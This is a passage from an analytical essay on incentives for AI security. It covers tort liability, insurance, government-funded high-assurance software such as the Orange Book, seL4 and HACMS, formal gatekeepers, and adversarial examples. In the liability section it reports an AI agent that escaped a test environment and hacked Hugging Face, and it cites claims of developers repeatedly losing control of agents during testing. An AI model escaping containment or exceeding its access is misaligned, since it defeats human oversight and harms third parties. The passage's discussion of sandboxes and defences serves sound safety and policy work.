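Evidence of what buyers will give up for security would also help. A company could offer businesses the same agent with and without strict separation, at the same price, and publish how many chose the less capable, separated version. If many chose it for payments and confidential records, that would be a good sign that customers will pay for the adversarial-grade standard where they are the victims. If almost everyone chose the version without separation and attacks kept rising, outside funders would have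 a stronger case for paying researchers to reduce the number of tasks that separation makes impossible.

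## Legal liability and insurance

Customers who won't pay extra for a secure agent may still sue if an insecure one harms them, and so may people who never bought it. A company that expects to compensate victims has a reason to protect them. In the earlier example of a company that took two safety steps when society wanted five, liability would make the company stand to lose more than the original $5 billion.

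### Negligence and strict liability

Tort law determines when someone who harms another person has to pay compensation. Usually the victim must prove negligence, meaning that the other side failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, whoever caused the harm pays, however careful they were. Tiger owners are strictly liable in many places, as Kahn (2026) explains in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*. American law treats blasting with dynamite the same way, because it is uncommon and can badly hurt bystanders even when done carefully. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developing frontier AI fits this description. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, also thinks American courts already have the framework they need.

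If a criminal uses a new jailbreak to shut down a hospital's network and the hospital has to prove negligence, the AI company can reply that its safeguards were as good as anyone else's. That defence gives companies a reason to match their competitors but not to go much further. Under strict liability, a company saves money whenever it prevents a harm, so it has a reason to look for safeguards that nobody else has thought of.

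The hospital would still have to show that the model caused the harm. It might also have to persuade a court not to put all the blame on the criminal, which courts often do when the defendant couldn't have foreseen the crime. Kahn also warns that strict liability could discourage open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' lines of business, presumably because a company that has to pay for its customers' mistakes would rather be in control.

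### Companies that can't pay

A court can't collect money that a company doesn't have. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that causes $100,000 of harm as if it caused $30,000, because that is the most they can lose.

In a hypothetical example, an AI company has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but if the company has only $50 billion, its own expected loss is $50 million. The socially optimal level of care x minimises x + p(x) × L, where p(x) is the probability of an accident and L is the harm. A company that has assets y, smaller than L, and cares only about its average wealth will instead minimise x + p(x) × y. The company in the example would therefore take only as much care as if the harm were $50 billion.

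Shavell found that the problem is often less severe under negligence. Suppose the company could halve the risk for $40 million, which would benefit society by $500 million. Under strict liability, the company would save only $25 million, so it wouldn't take the precaution. Under negligence, if a court would accept the precaution as reasonable care, taking it would free the company from liability. That would save the company $50 million, so it would spend the $40 million. If the precaution cost $200 million, the company would refuse under either rule, although it would still be worthwhile for society. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a reply to Shavell, argues that strict liability can lead to more care than negligence when the care costs money. Strict liability is certainly easier for a judge to apply, because the judge doesn't have to decide which safeguards a developer should have had.

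Some companies that build leading models now have stock-market values above $1 trillion. If the company in the example were worth $1.5 trillion, its owners could in principle lose the full $1 trillion, and their expected loss would be the same as society's. But market value mostly reflects investors' estimates of future profits, which the company can't pay to victims. If the disaster cut its value by 90%, to $150 billion, victims could collect at most about 15 cents for each dollar of harm. The owners would have lost $1.35 trillion, so a high market value may do more to make a company careful than to compensate victims. But the owners can't lose more than their whole investment, so a $10 trillion disaster would cost them little more than a $1 trillion one.

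A company also may not be able to count on the government to step in. According to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent has said that the government won't be a "liability shield" for AI labs.

Shavell considered several remedies: compulsory liability insurance, a minimum level of assets, making related parties such as parent companies pay, direct safety regulation, and criminal penalties. All have drawbacks. A minimum-asset rule, for example, can exclude a firm that could easily afford the average harm it causes but not the worst accident. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that US senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced AI to face criminal as well as civil liability for its misuse.

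### Weil's punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil instead proposes making companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. He argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims. When a company causes a smaller accident, he therefore wants courts to add punitive damages for the larger disaster it risked.

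The hypothetical company can pay $50 billion of the $1 trillion, which leaves $950 billion unpaid. At a probability of 0.1%, the expected unpaid harm is $950 million. Suppose the same risky behaviour also has a 5% chance of causing a $10 million accident. If a court awarded $19 billion in punitive damages after that accident, the company would expect to pay 5% of $19 billion, or $950 million. Adding the $50 million it already expected to lose brings its expected liability to $1 billion, the same as the expected harm. The threat of these damages is credible because the company can afford $19 billion.

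Punitive damages for small accidents help prevent a catastrophe only if small accidents come before large ones and have similar causes. A company could also cut the chance of the $10 million accident from 5% to 0.5% and leave the disaster just as likely. Its expected punitive damages would still fall from $950 million to $95 million. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this is a potential problem. He wants the damages to depend heavily on how closely the small harm and the catastrophic risk rise and fall together. A court would then have to estimate both that relationship and the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and experts' estimates of that chance differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

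American constitutional law is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation would rarely be acceptable, and in the example they are 1,900 times. In 2007 it ruled that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, so it's hard to see how a jury could punish a company for harm that hasn't happened to anybody. New legislation might help, but it would face constitutional limits too.

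Weil writes that most objections to his proposals come from people who doubt that AI could be catastrophic or that the proposals are politically possible. But some experts who take the risk seriously see a smaller role for the courts than he does. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung think tort law should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation is in place. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the main problem, the risk that companies impose on other people. That is true in principle, but a regulator can act before the first accident, when a court can't yet award damages.

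Weil also wants companies to carry liability insurance, with requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. This would make more money available for victims, if insurers are willing to sell it.

### The new European rules

The European Union has gone further than the United States in writing AI into its liability law. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, applies to products that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, and it counts software as a product, including software that people use over the internet. *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

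The table applies the directive's list of harms to some possible AI failures. "Yes" applies only if the victim can show that a defect caused the harm.

| Harm | Could the victim claim? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot contributes to a user's medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |
| An agent destroys someone's family photos, and there is no backup | Yes |
| A faulty AI system injures a passer-by | Yes |
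| A hijacked agent sends a customer's savings to a thief | No |
| An agent deletes a business's records | No |
| An agent leaks someone's medical history | No |

Victims in the last three cases may have claims under other laws, such as contract or data protection law. But the first two "no" answers cover much of what worries firms about prompt injection. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. It adds that the directive won't change this, because it covers injuries but not lost money.

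Where the directive applies, a product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect, even if it carries a warning label. The company can't limit its liability by contract, and national governments can't cap it. The company owes the same amount even if an attacker contributed to the harm by exploiting a security flaw that made the product defective.

Victims also get help proving their claims. Once they have a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The evidence could include internal records that outsiders rarely see, such as those explaining why the company chose a weaker safeguard. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, victims may have to show only that a defect, or its role in the harm, is likely.

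Jailbreaks will be a harder test of the directive. The industry knows that testers keep finding them, so a developer could hardly claim that the weakness was undiscoverable. But it could argue that the public isn't entitled to expect a model that no criminal can break, or that using a chatbot to plan a murder isn't a reasonably foreseeable use. Nobody will know how far the directive reaches beyond the product-grade standard until courts decide such cases.

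It also leaves out most harm during testing, since it covers products on the market or in commercial use. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such rules after recent incidents with AI agents. In October, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for new rules, and a centre-right member replied that the EU's AI Act was enough, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

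### American lawsuits

Some American lawsuits concern what chatbots tell their users or say about other people. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge let most of the case go ahead in May 2025, and in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle it and several similar cases. The settlements may have cost the companies a lot, but they produced no verdict from which other companies could learn what the law requires.

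Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* notes that several families had sued over teenagers who died by suicide or harmed themselves. The company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), so the lawsuits probably weren't the only cause. It hopes to sell itself and will close if no suitable buyer appears. Anyone with an unpaid claim will have to compete with its other creditors. A start-up can run out of money over harm to a small number of people, so Shavell's problem can arise without a trillion-dollar disaster.

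Hallucinations have been harder to sue over. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that someone had accused him of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 because the journalist hadn't believed the claim, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters couldn't show any damage.

The biggest test of whether courts can address more than individual injuries began on November 16, 2026, when California sued OpenAI. That July, an OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls OpenAI a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also accuses the company of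 misleading the public about safety. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The attorney general considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

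The known damage was small, and Porcaro wrote in July that the stolen data seemed fairly harmless. An ordinary claim for compensation might have cost OpenAI very little, but California is suing over the danger as well as the damage. If California wins, a court could order better safeguards before a serious disaster happens, and the order would bind OpenAI even if the company could never pay for the damage from one. The case is only weeks old, though, and no court has ruled on these claims. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI was already facing another lawsuit over its agents' attacks. Anthropic warned at about the same time that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

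### What an insurer can do

Once companies expect to pay for harm, many will want insurance, which puts the insurer's own money at stake. Suppose an insurer covers a firm's AI agent for up to $20 million and estimates a 2% chance each year of paying the full amount, for an expected payout of $400,000 a year. If an audit shows that requiring human approval for large payments would cut the chance to 1%, the insurer can offer to lower the premium by $200,000. It can also make the approvals a condition of cover and refuse to pay if the firm switches them off.

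Shavell found that insurance leads to the right amount of care if the insurer can see how careful the customer is. If it can't, a fully insured customer has no financial reason to be careful, and compulsory insurance would make things worse. An insurer can check fairly easily whether a safeguard classifier is running, but it would struggle to tell whether staff take the alerts seriously.

Because the policy has a limit, the insurer has even less reason than the invented company to prevent a catastrophe. With $50 million of coverage and a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, it expects to lose only $50,000.

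Insurers also worry about many claims arriving together. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses for $5 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a full claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer will pay about 100 of them, or $500 million, and the number will rarely exceed 130. But if all the businesses use the same model and one flaw would affect them all, the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $50 billion. The average loss is the same, but the insurer might not survive. It may decide that excluding AI from its policies is safer than pricing the risk.

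### Exclusions and AI policies

Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drawn up a wider exclusion for some professional and management liability policies, which applies to almost any use of AI. If an insurer adds an exclusion like these at renewal, a business that doesn't read the new policy carefully could lose cover without realising it.

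An exclusion can still encourage caution, because a business that has to bear its own losses may insist on a safer model. The business may instead take the risk, and then its victims have no insurer to collect from.

Specialist insurers are trying to fill the gap. Armilla, which works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began selling cover in 2025 for losses when an AI tool performs much worse than expected. It has offered limits of up to $25 million. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has advertised up to $50 million in cover for businesses that sell or use AI agents. These amounts could help with losses from a bad refund policy or a leaked customer database, but $50 million would cover only 0.005% of a trillion-dollar loss.

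AIUC also runs AIUC-1, the closest thing to an insurer's safety code for AI agents. Its six parts cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. To get a certificate, a firm needs an independent audit and tests of its agent for vulnerability to jailbreaks and prompt injection, invented facts, harmful answers, and unsafe tool use. The firm must repeat the tests every three months and renew the certificate every year. The part on society calls for measures against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse.

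This is more than most customers could check themselves. A tester that also sells insurance has a reason to be strict, at least if it shares the losses, which partly answers Anderson's worry about evaluators who depend on the companies they evaluate. But the standard mostly applies to firms that build agents on top of someone else's model. These firms can limit an agent's tools, while the model's underlying resistance to misuse depends on its developer. There is also no public record yet of whether certified agents cause fewer losses than others.

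### The record of cyber insurance

Insurance against hacking has existed for much longer, and for years it did little to improve security. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues at the RAND Corporation studied cyber policies that insurers had filed with American state regulators. They reported in 2019 that insurers set prices in very different ways, and that some charged a flat rate regardless of a customer's security. In 2021 the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded that cyber insurance had contributed less to security than governments and businesses had hoped.

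A wave of ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, made cyber insurance much less profitable. Insurers raised prices sharply in 2021 and began to require basic protections, such as a second login step and secure backups. Many firms that had put off these measures adopted them to get cover. So insurers can raise standards, but in this case they did so after losing a lot of money.

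It is less clear whether this prevented many attacks. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared customers' security questionnaires with their claims, and reported in 2023 that organisations which had hardened their computer settings were nearly six times less likely to have an incident. Those organisations may have been more careful in other ways too, and some of the protections would have spread without insurers. But the comparison shows that an insurer with enough claims can learn which precautions seem to matter. AI insurers don't have that many claims, and they could only get enough claims for catastrophes if many catastrophes happened.

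Cyber insurers also retreated from the largest risks. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion after the 2017 NotPetya attack, which the US government blamed on Russia. Its insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied, but American courts rejected the argument. Lloyd's then required its insurers, from March 2023, to exclude certain state-backed attacks from cyber policies. If AI insurance develops in the same way, it will raise the standard of protection against ordinary hacking and fraud but exclude attacks that could damage a whole country.

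*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* is more hopeful about insurance against catastrophes. It argues that a specialised insurer, or one that AI companies own together, could improve safety if governments made catastrophe cover compulsory. Such an insurer would have a few large customers, so it could examine each one closely. But governments would have to create this institution, and the present market isn't moving towards it.

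### Harms within reach

Courts and insurers handle harm best when it is moderate in size, fairly frequent and has an obvious source. When a chatbot injures a user, the conversation is evidence and the family knows whom to sue. When an agent makes a bad payment, the firm can check its records, and it may have a contract that says who bears the loss. In these cases, liability can make a company take more precautions than its customers would ask for, especially where customers can't see the danger in advance.

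Harm to strangers is much harder to trace. Someone who loses money to a well-written scam email will probably never learn which model wrote it, or whether a person did. If only one victim in 20 can identify the company, the company pays for 5% of the harm and has a reason to prevent only that much. With an open-weight model, there may be no record of the conversation. A developer that charges nothing for such a model, or for anything connected with it, may also fall outside the European directive.

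A court might be able to trace the cause of a biological attack or power grid failure, but the harm could exceed the company's assets and whatever an insurer would cover. Liability would still matter to the company's owners, who could lose their whole investment, but it would give them almost no reason to care whether an attack killed ten thousand people or ten million.

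## What government-funded high-assurance software achieved

When customers, courts and insurers don't push a company to make its products secure enough, a government can pay for the extra security itself. The United States tried this with computers. By 1970 its armed forces wanted to run classified and unclassified work on the same machines, which would have to resist a skilled spy with a legitimate account. Hardly any other customer needed that much security.

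### The Orange Book

At first the Pentagon paid research contractors to build secure systems. In the late 1970s it decided instead to publish a standard and test commercial products against it, leaving computer makers to develop the products themselves in the hope of selling them to the government.

The standard came out in 1983, and people called it the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) gives the number of evaluations completed each year, and the table adds up these numbers.

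| Class | What it called for | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal or no protection | – |
| C1 | Users can decide who may open their files | 1 |
| C2 | Audit records, and no leftover data from deleted files | 32 |
| B1 | Labels such as "secret", with rules that users can't override | 28 |
| B2 | A formal, documented security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the design follows the policy | 5 |
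| A1 | A formal proof that the design follows the policy | 4 |

The totals count some products more than once because they were evaluated several times. Even A1 required a proof only about the design, not about the code. A higher class, A2, had been drafted for proofs about code, but the tools weren't ready. In one of the few early successes, specialists verified perhaps two to six lines a day. Probably fewer than 200 people had the skill.

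Officials expected companies to start at C2 and work their way up. Most stopped at C2 or B1, and only 15 of the 76 evaluations were at B2 or above. The government had more success with a lower requirement. A 1987 policy required agencies to use C2 systems for national security information, and most large computer makers then had their standard operating systems evaluated at that class. Lipner isn't sure that the policy changed much, because companies might have added the same features anyway.

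At the highest assurance levels, the government undermined its own standard by asking for strong security and then waiving the requirement, often because a less secure product was cheaper and more modern. The standard was also slow to follow the technology. Schaefer notes in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the standard's classes were written for standalone computers just as computers were being networked.

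The Common Criteria, an international scheme, replaced the Orange Book around 1999. Its seven levels measure how closely evaluators examine a product. At level 1 they mostly check that its security functions work. At level 4, about as high as ordinary commercial products usually go, they also review the design and source code. Level 7 requires a formally verified design. A buyer can't tell from the level alone what the product protects against, because a company can choose a short list of functions and have those examined very closely.

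Close examination didn't guarantee security either. Lipner reports that when independent researchers began looking for flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s, evaluated products did no better than others. Most of the evaluated products were in the lower classes, so this is weak evidence about A1. But evaluators had demanded a lot of design documents, and the scheme's members eventually decided that this had brought no benefit. In 2014 the American branch stopped evaluating whole operating systems because the extra security didn't justify the cost. An AI standard could fail in the same way if it has evaluators check documents instead of attacking the product.

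### A secure product that nobody bought

Digital Equipment, then a leading computer maker, aimed for A1. In 1981 it began developing a security kernel for its VAX computers. A security kernel is the core software that controls access to everything else on the machine. A prototype was running by 1984, and customers began full tests at their own sites in late 1989. The tests went very well, but Digital cancelled the product in 1990.

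Steven Lipner, who later wrote the history of the Orange Book, managed the group and made the decision. He thought too few customers would buy the product. Export controls would have made it hard to sell even to close allies. The hardware it ran on had become slow and expensive compared with newer VAX machines. Digital had left out Ethernet networking to save time, and potential customers complained. The product also let many people share one large computer, at a time when most were moving to their own workstations. Digital could have fixed some of these problems, but it didn't expect to earn the money back. Some of the engineers, however, thought there were enough potential users.

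Honeywell had a similar experience with SCOMP, the first system to reach A1. It sold fewer than 30 copies of the original version and never broke even. When it planned a new version, its marketing staff estimated that A1 would open up at most 5% more of the market than B3, so Honeywell stopped doing formal proofs and aimed for B3. This is a real case of the stopping rule in the economic argument, because the company compared the next step with what customers would pay for it.

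Security also delayed the products, which reduced demand and left fewer customers to share the cost. Blacker, a set of devices for protecting a military network, spent five years in evaluation before receiving its A1 rating in 1991.

*Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) covers mostly engineering lessons, such as how to divide a system into layers and keep the trusted part small. Lipner later judged the whole programme more harshly. He thinks it probably did more harm than good, because the Orange Book led researchers and companies into work that customers didn't value, and the government was too small a market to change how companies built their products. His years on the companies' side may have influenced this view, but Honeywell's sales support his second point.

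The Orange Book therefore supports the view that companies stop too early, but it is a poor example of outside funding. For products like Digital's, the government mainly offered the hope of future sales. The best-known later project did have direct public funding.

### What seL4's proof covers

seL4 is a microkernel, a very small core for an operating system. A bug in a kernel can damage anything else on the computer, so a small kernel without bugs is a good foundation for everything above it. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe how a group in Australia proved that seL4 does what its specification says.

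The proof links three descriptions of the kernel:

1. An abstract specification says what each operation should do.
2. A more detailed specification says how the kernel does it. The group produced this automatically from a working prototype.
3. The actual kernel is a program in the language C, written by hand for speed.

The group proved that the C program can do only what the detailed specification allows, and that the detailed specification allows only what the abstract specification allows. So if the abstract specification never lets one program overwrite another's memory without permission, the kernel never does either. Further proofs cover access control and information leaks between programs, and show that the compiled machine code matches the C.

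Unlike red-teaming, this proof covers every possible input, including those that nobody has thought of. But Klein and colleagues assumed that the hardware, start-up code, cache management and a small amount of hand-written assembly code were correct. In 2018 researchers revealed the Spectre attacks, which use timing to extract secrets from many common processors. A proof that assumes the hardware is correct can't rule out attacks like that. In 2014 the proof covered only the versions of seL4 for certain ARM processors, not the Intel version.

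By then the kernel had about 10,000 lines of code, and the proofs and specifications had 480,000. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, estimates that the original work took about 25 person-years, including new research and tools, and thinks it could repeat the job in under 10. At 10 person-years, the job's 8,700 lines of code would work out to roughly four lines per person per working day. Specialists in the early 1980s worked about as fast, although probably on simpler programs.

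Gernot Heiser, the group's founder, estimated that designing, building and verifying seL4 cost less than $400 per line, excluding one-off spending on tools (*Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff*, on his blog microkerneldude, 2016). That was only two to three times the cost of a similar kernel built a few years earlier without any proof. Trustworthy Systems also cites an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for level 6 of the Common Criteria, which would give less assurance.

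These figures don't carry over to large programs. Researchers who studied proofs of this kind found that effort grew roughly with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as large would take a hundred times the work. If engineers could split the system into ten parts and verify each separately, it would take only ten times the work. It therefore makes sense to prove that the parts are isolated from each other and leave much of what is inside them unproved.

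### A helicopter that hackers couldn't take over

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested this idea on a small quadcopter and a Boeing helicopter, the Unmanned Little Bird, which can fly with or without a pilot. The programme was called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). *DARPA's HACMS Program* (Fisher) explains that researchers developed their tools on the quadcopter, whose software was open to everyone, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter, which outsiders couldn't access. The same arrangement might suit AI, since outside researchers often can't work on a company's own model. They could develop tools on open-weight models, and the company could then apply them to its own.

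According to DARPA's *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers were confident that the original helicopter was immune to hacking, but a red team soon took control of its flight computer. Engineers then rebuilt the system with verified software and divided it into sealed partitions. The red team had six weeks to break in again but failed.

DARPA then made the test harder by giving the red team control of the partition that ran the camera. The team couldn't break out of that partition or interfere with anything else. The team tried again while the helicopter was in the air with two test pilots on board, who noticed no difference in how it flew.

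Much of the software in these vehicles was never verified, and the red team could still do some damage. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019), the in-flight attack compromised some subsystems but didn't affect safe operation. On the quadcopter, attackers couldn't reach the flight controls, but they might still have been able to disrupt the camera over unprotected Wi-Fi, according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017).

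A more important gap is in how the verified autopilot software handled incoming commands. Part of it checked that every command was authenticated and correctly formatted. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that this protects only against malformed messages, so an attacker who manages to send a correctly formatted command can still cause harm. Prompt injection is mostly this kind of attack, because a hostile sentence in an email is well-formed English.

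DARPA says nobody has hacked the system since. It funded the programme and so has a reason to praise it, but it also gave attackers a foothold inside the system and then put people on board, which few AI companies have done. DARPA has since used the programme's tools on satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. DARPA (2025) says the tools are publicly available and that parts of government and industry use them.

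### Who paid for seL4

The Australian government funded the original work through NICTA, a national research centre. American defence money later funded the HACMS project that used seL4. That project was worth US$18 million over four and a half years, shared between NICTA, Boeing, Rockwell Collins, the software company Galois and the University of Minnesota, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*.

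The group made seL4 open source in 2014. NICTA became part of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, in 2015, and CSIRO disbanded the group in May 2021. According to iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS*, CSIRO called formal methods "a mature area of technology" that now had good support elsewhere. Heiser disagreed strongly in *Trustworthy Systems Research is Done* (microkerneldude, 2021).

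Money may have been part of the reason. InnovationAus quoted CSIRO's chief executive as saying that earlier technology from the same team had gone into 2 billion mobile devices but brought in no continuing royalties.

The work survived the cut. Less than two weeks later, the University of New South Wales gave the group six months of funding, as iTnews' *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline* reported, and it took the group back that July. The developers had already launched the seL4 Foundation in April 2020 to bring in companies that use the kernel. An Australian Research Council grant helped pay for later proofs for another type of processor, according to Trustworthy Systems. Some of the original researchers started Proofcraft, a company that sells verification work.

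But six months after the cut, Heiser wrote in microkerneldude's *Dishonest and Contradictory* (2021) that he was mostly working 60-hour weeks to repair the damage. Proofs need maintenance whenever the code changes, so a funder who pays only for the first version may end up with a proof about software that nobody runs any more.

seL4 is now used in defence and aerospace, and the Chinese carmaker NIO has built part of its vehicle operating system on it. That is more than Digital achieved, although most of the world's computers still run kernels without such a proof.

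### What a proof could say about an AI system

seL4 has a precise specification. "Do not help anyone build a weapon" doesn't. To turn it into mathematics, someone would have to define help, which depends on what the user already knows and what they do next. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about phishing emails applies here too, because the harmful part may be something that the model never sees.

A company could replace the vague rule with a precise one, such as that no answer leaves its servers if a safeguard classifier scores it above 0.5. An ordinary program can enforce that rule, and engineers could verify the program. But the protection would be only as good as the classifier, which attackers would keep trying to fool.

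Even a precise specification can be wrong. The main security model behind the Orange Book came with a theorem meant to show that a system was secure. In 1985 John McLean, a computer scientist at the US Naval Research Laboratory, described an imaginary system that responds to every request by lowering all its secrets to the lowest classification. He argued that the theorem held even for this system, which nobody would have wanted to buy. Others disputed whether this refuted the model.

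Proofs are more promising for the ordinary software around a model, which controls what an agent can reach.

| Rule | Can engineers specify it? | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can change files in only one folder | Yes | It puts bad code in that folder |
| The agent can't spend more than $500 a day | Yes | It pays $500 to a criminal |
| Code in the sandbox can't reach the internet | Yes, given correct hardware | Someone connects the sandbox to a machine that can |
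| Confidential data never goes to an outside address | Mostly | The rule blocks useful work, or data leaks through timing |
| The model never helps with a weapon | No | – |

Permissions and sandboxes are the closest match to HACMS. A hijacked agent would be like the red team in the camera partition, able to misuse whatever the partition contains but not to get out. This containment would be valuable even if nobody can make the model robust, and it would also help with accidents. It wouldn't help when a malicious user only wants information, since the user is supposed to receive the model's answer.

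Rules about where data may go have a less encouraging history. They closely resemble the Orange Book's labels, which were meant to keep secret information from people without clearance. Commercial customers didn't want the labels. The Naval Research Laboratory tried such a system for military email, and it was almost unusable. The designers had to exempt some "trusted" programs from the rules, and each exemption weakened the guarantee. CaMeL, the research design that separates an agent's instructions from untrusted data, faces a similar trade-off. Email assistants are among the products that companies most want to sell, but email is about the hardest place to apply such rules.

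### Safeguarded AI

The UK government is funding an attempt to take this further. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme that David Dalrymple designed. The programme aims to put a "gatekeeper" between a powerful AI and the equipment it controls.

For an electricity grid, engineers would write a mathematical model and a list of states the grid must never enter. The AI would propose a plan for running the grid, along with a proof that the plan avoids those states or keeps the chance of entering one below some limit. A simple program would check the proof and reject the plan if the proof failed, so nobody would need to understand or trust the AI.

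ARIA planned to give £18 million of this to a single organisation that would develop the AI side. In late 2025 it dropped that plan because ordinary frontier models were improving quickly, and put more effort into the mathematical tools those models could use. This is a good example of a funder considering what companies will do anyway and moving its money accordingly.

The approach depends on the mathematical model being right. seL4's researchers had to assume that a processor works as its manual says. A gatekeeper's designers have to make the same kind of assumption about power lines, weather and perhaps people. An accurate model seems achievable for some industrial equipment, where an accident could also hurt many people who aren't customers. It seems very hard to achieve for an agent that works with the public, and nobody has a usable mathematical model of what a stranger might do with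 advice about viruses.

### Cheaper proofs

seL4 has about 20 lines of proof for each line of code, while some newer systems have between 5 and 10. Proofs therefore seemed to be taking less work before AI could write them, but Heiser calls such comparisons misleading in *Benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (microkerneldude, 2025), because the systems use different languages and tools, and larger or more complicated programs need more proof per line.

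AI should make a bigger difference. Proofs suit language models unusually well because the proof checker rejects hallucinated steps and the model can try again. In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave off-the-shelf models 12,504 formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Verus, which verifies programs in Rust, and 27% in Lean, which mathematicians also use. The success rate on an easier task, completing proofs for existing Dafny programs, had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

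Most of these programs were far smaller than seL4, so the percentages can't be used to estimate what a kernel would cost. But models have improved a lot since then, and a rough calculation shows how cheap the writing could become. Assuming 20 tokens per line and $25 per million tokens, writing seL4's 480,000 lines of proof and specification once would take about 10 million tokens and cost about $240. If the model had to write a thousand lines for every line it kept, the cost would be about $240,000.

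Heiser's figures imply that verification added at most about $200 to $270 per line to the cost of seL4, or roughly $2 million in total. The AI would therefore be about eight times cheaper even with all that waste, and Heiser's figure excludes some later security proofs. The comparison omits the cost of reading the existing code and supervising the work. It also assumes that the model can eventually find every proof, which gets harder as programs become larger and more interconnected.

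Secure software would still cost money to write even if proofs were free. Heiser's comparison kernel, which had no proofs, cost between $130 and $200 per line, though AI can write much of that code too. The time saved may matter more than the money. Digital spent eight years getting its kernel to full customer tests, and by then the hardware was out of date. If a company could verify each new version overnight, its secure products could be up to date, and more customers might buy them without a subsidy.

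People still have to decide what to prove. Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that sorts a list and specifies only that the numbers in the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and the AI can prove that it does. A programmer would notice this gap immediately, but might miss a similar one in the rules for an agent with access to a hospital's records. As proofs get cheaper, more of the cost of high assurance will come from writing such rules and having skilled people look for what they leave out.

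## What a decade of academic research on adversarial examples achieved

The requirement for secure image recognition looks easy to state. If a program labels a photo as a cat, it should still do so after someone has changed the photo too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers, many of them at universities or with public grants, have worked on this problem since 2013 and haven't solved it.

### Small changes to pictures

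An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model fail. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported them in deep neural networks, the type of program behind modern image recognition. A network could give different labels to two pictures that looked identical to a person. The paper suggested that the misleading pictures might be extremely rare but lie close to almost every ordinary picture.

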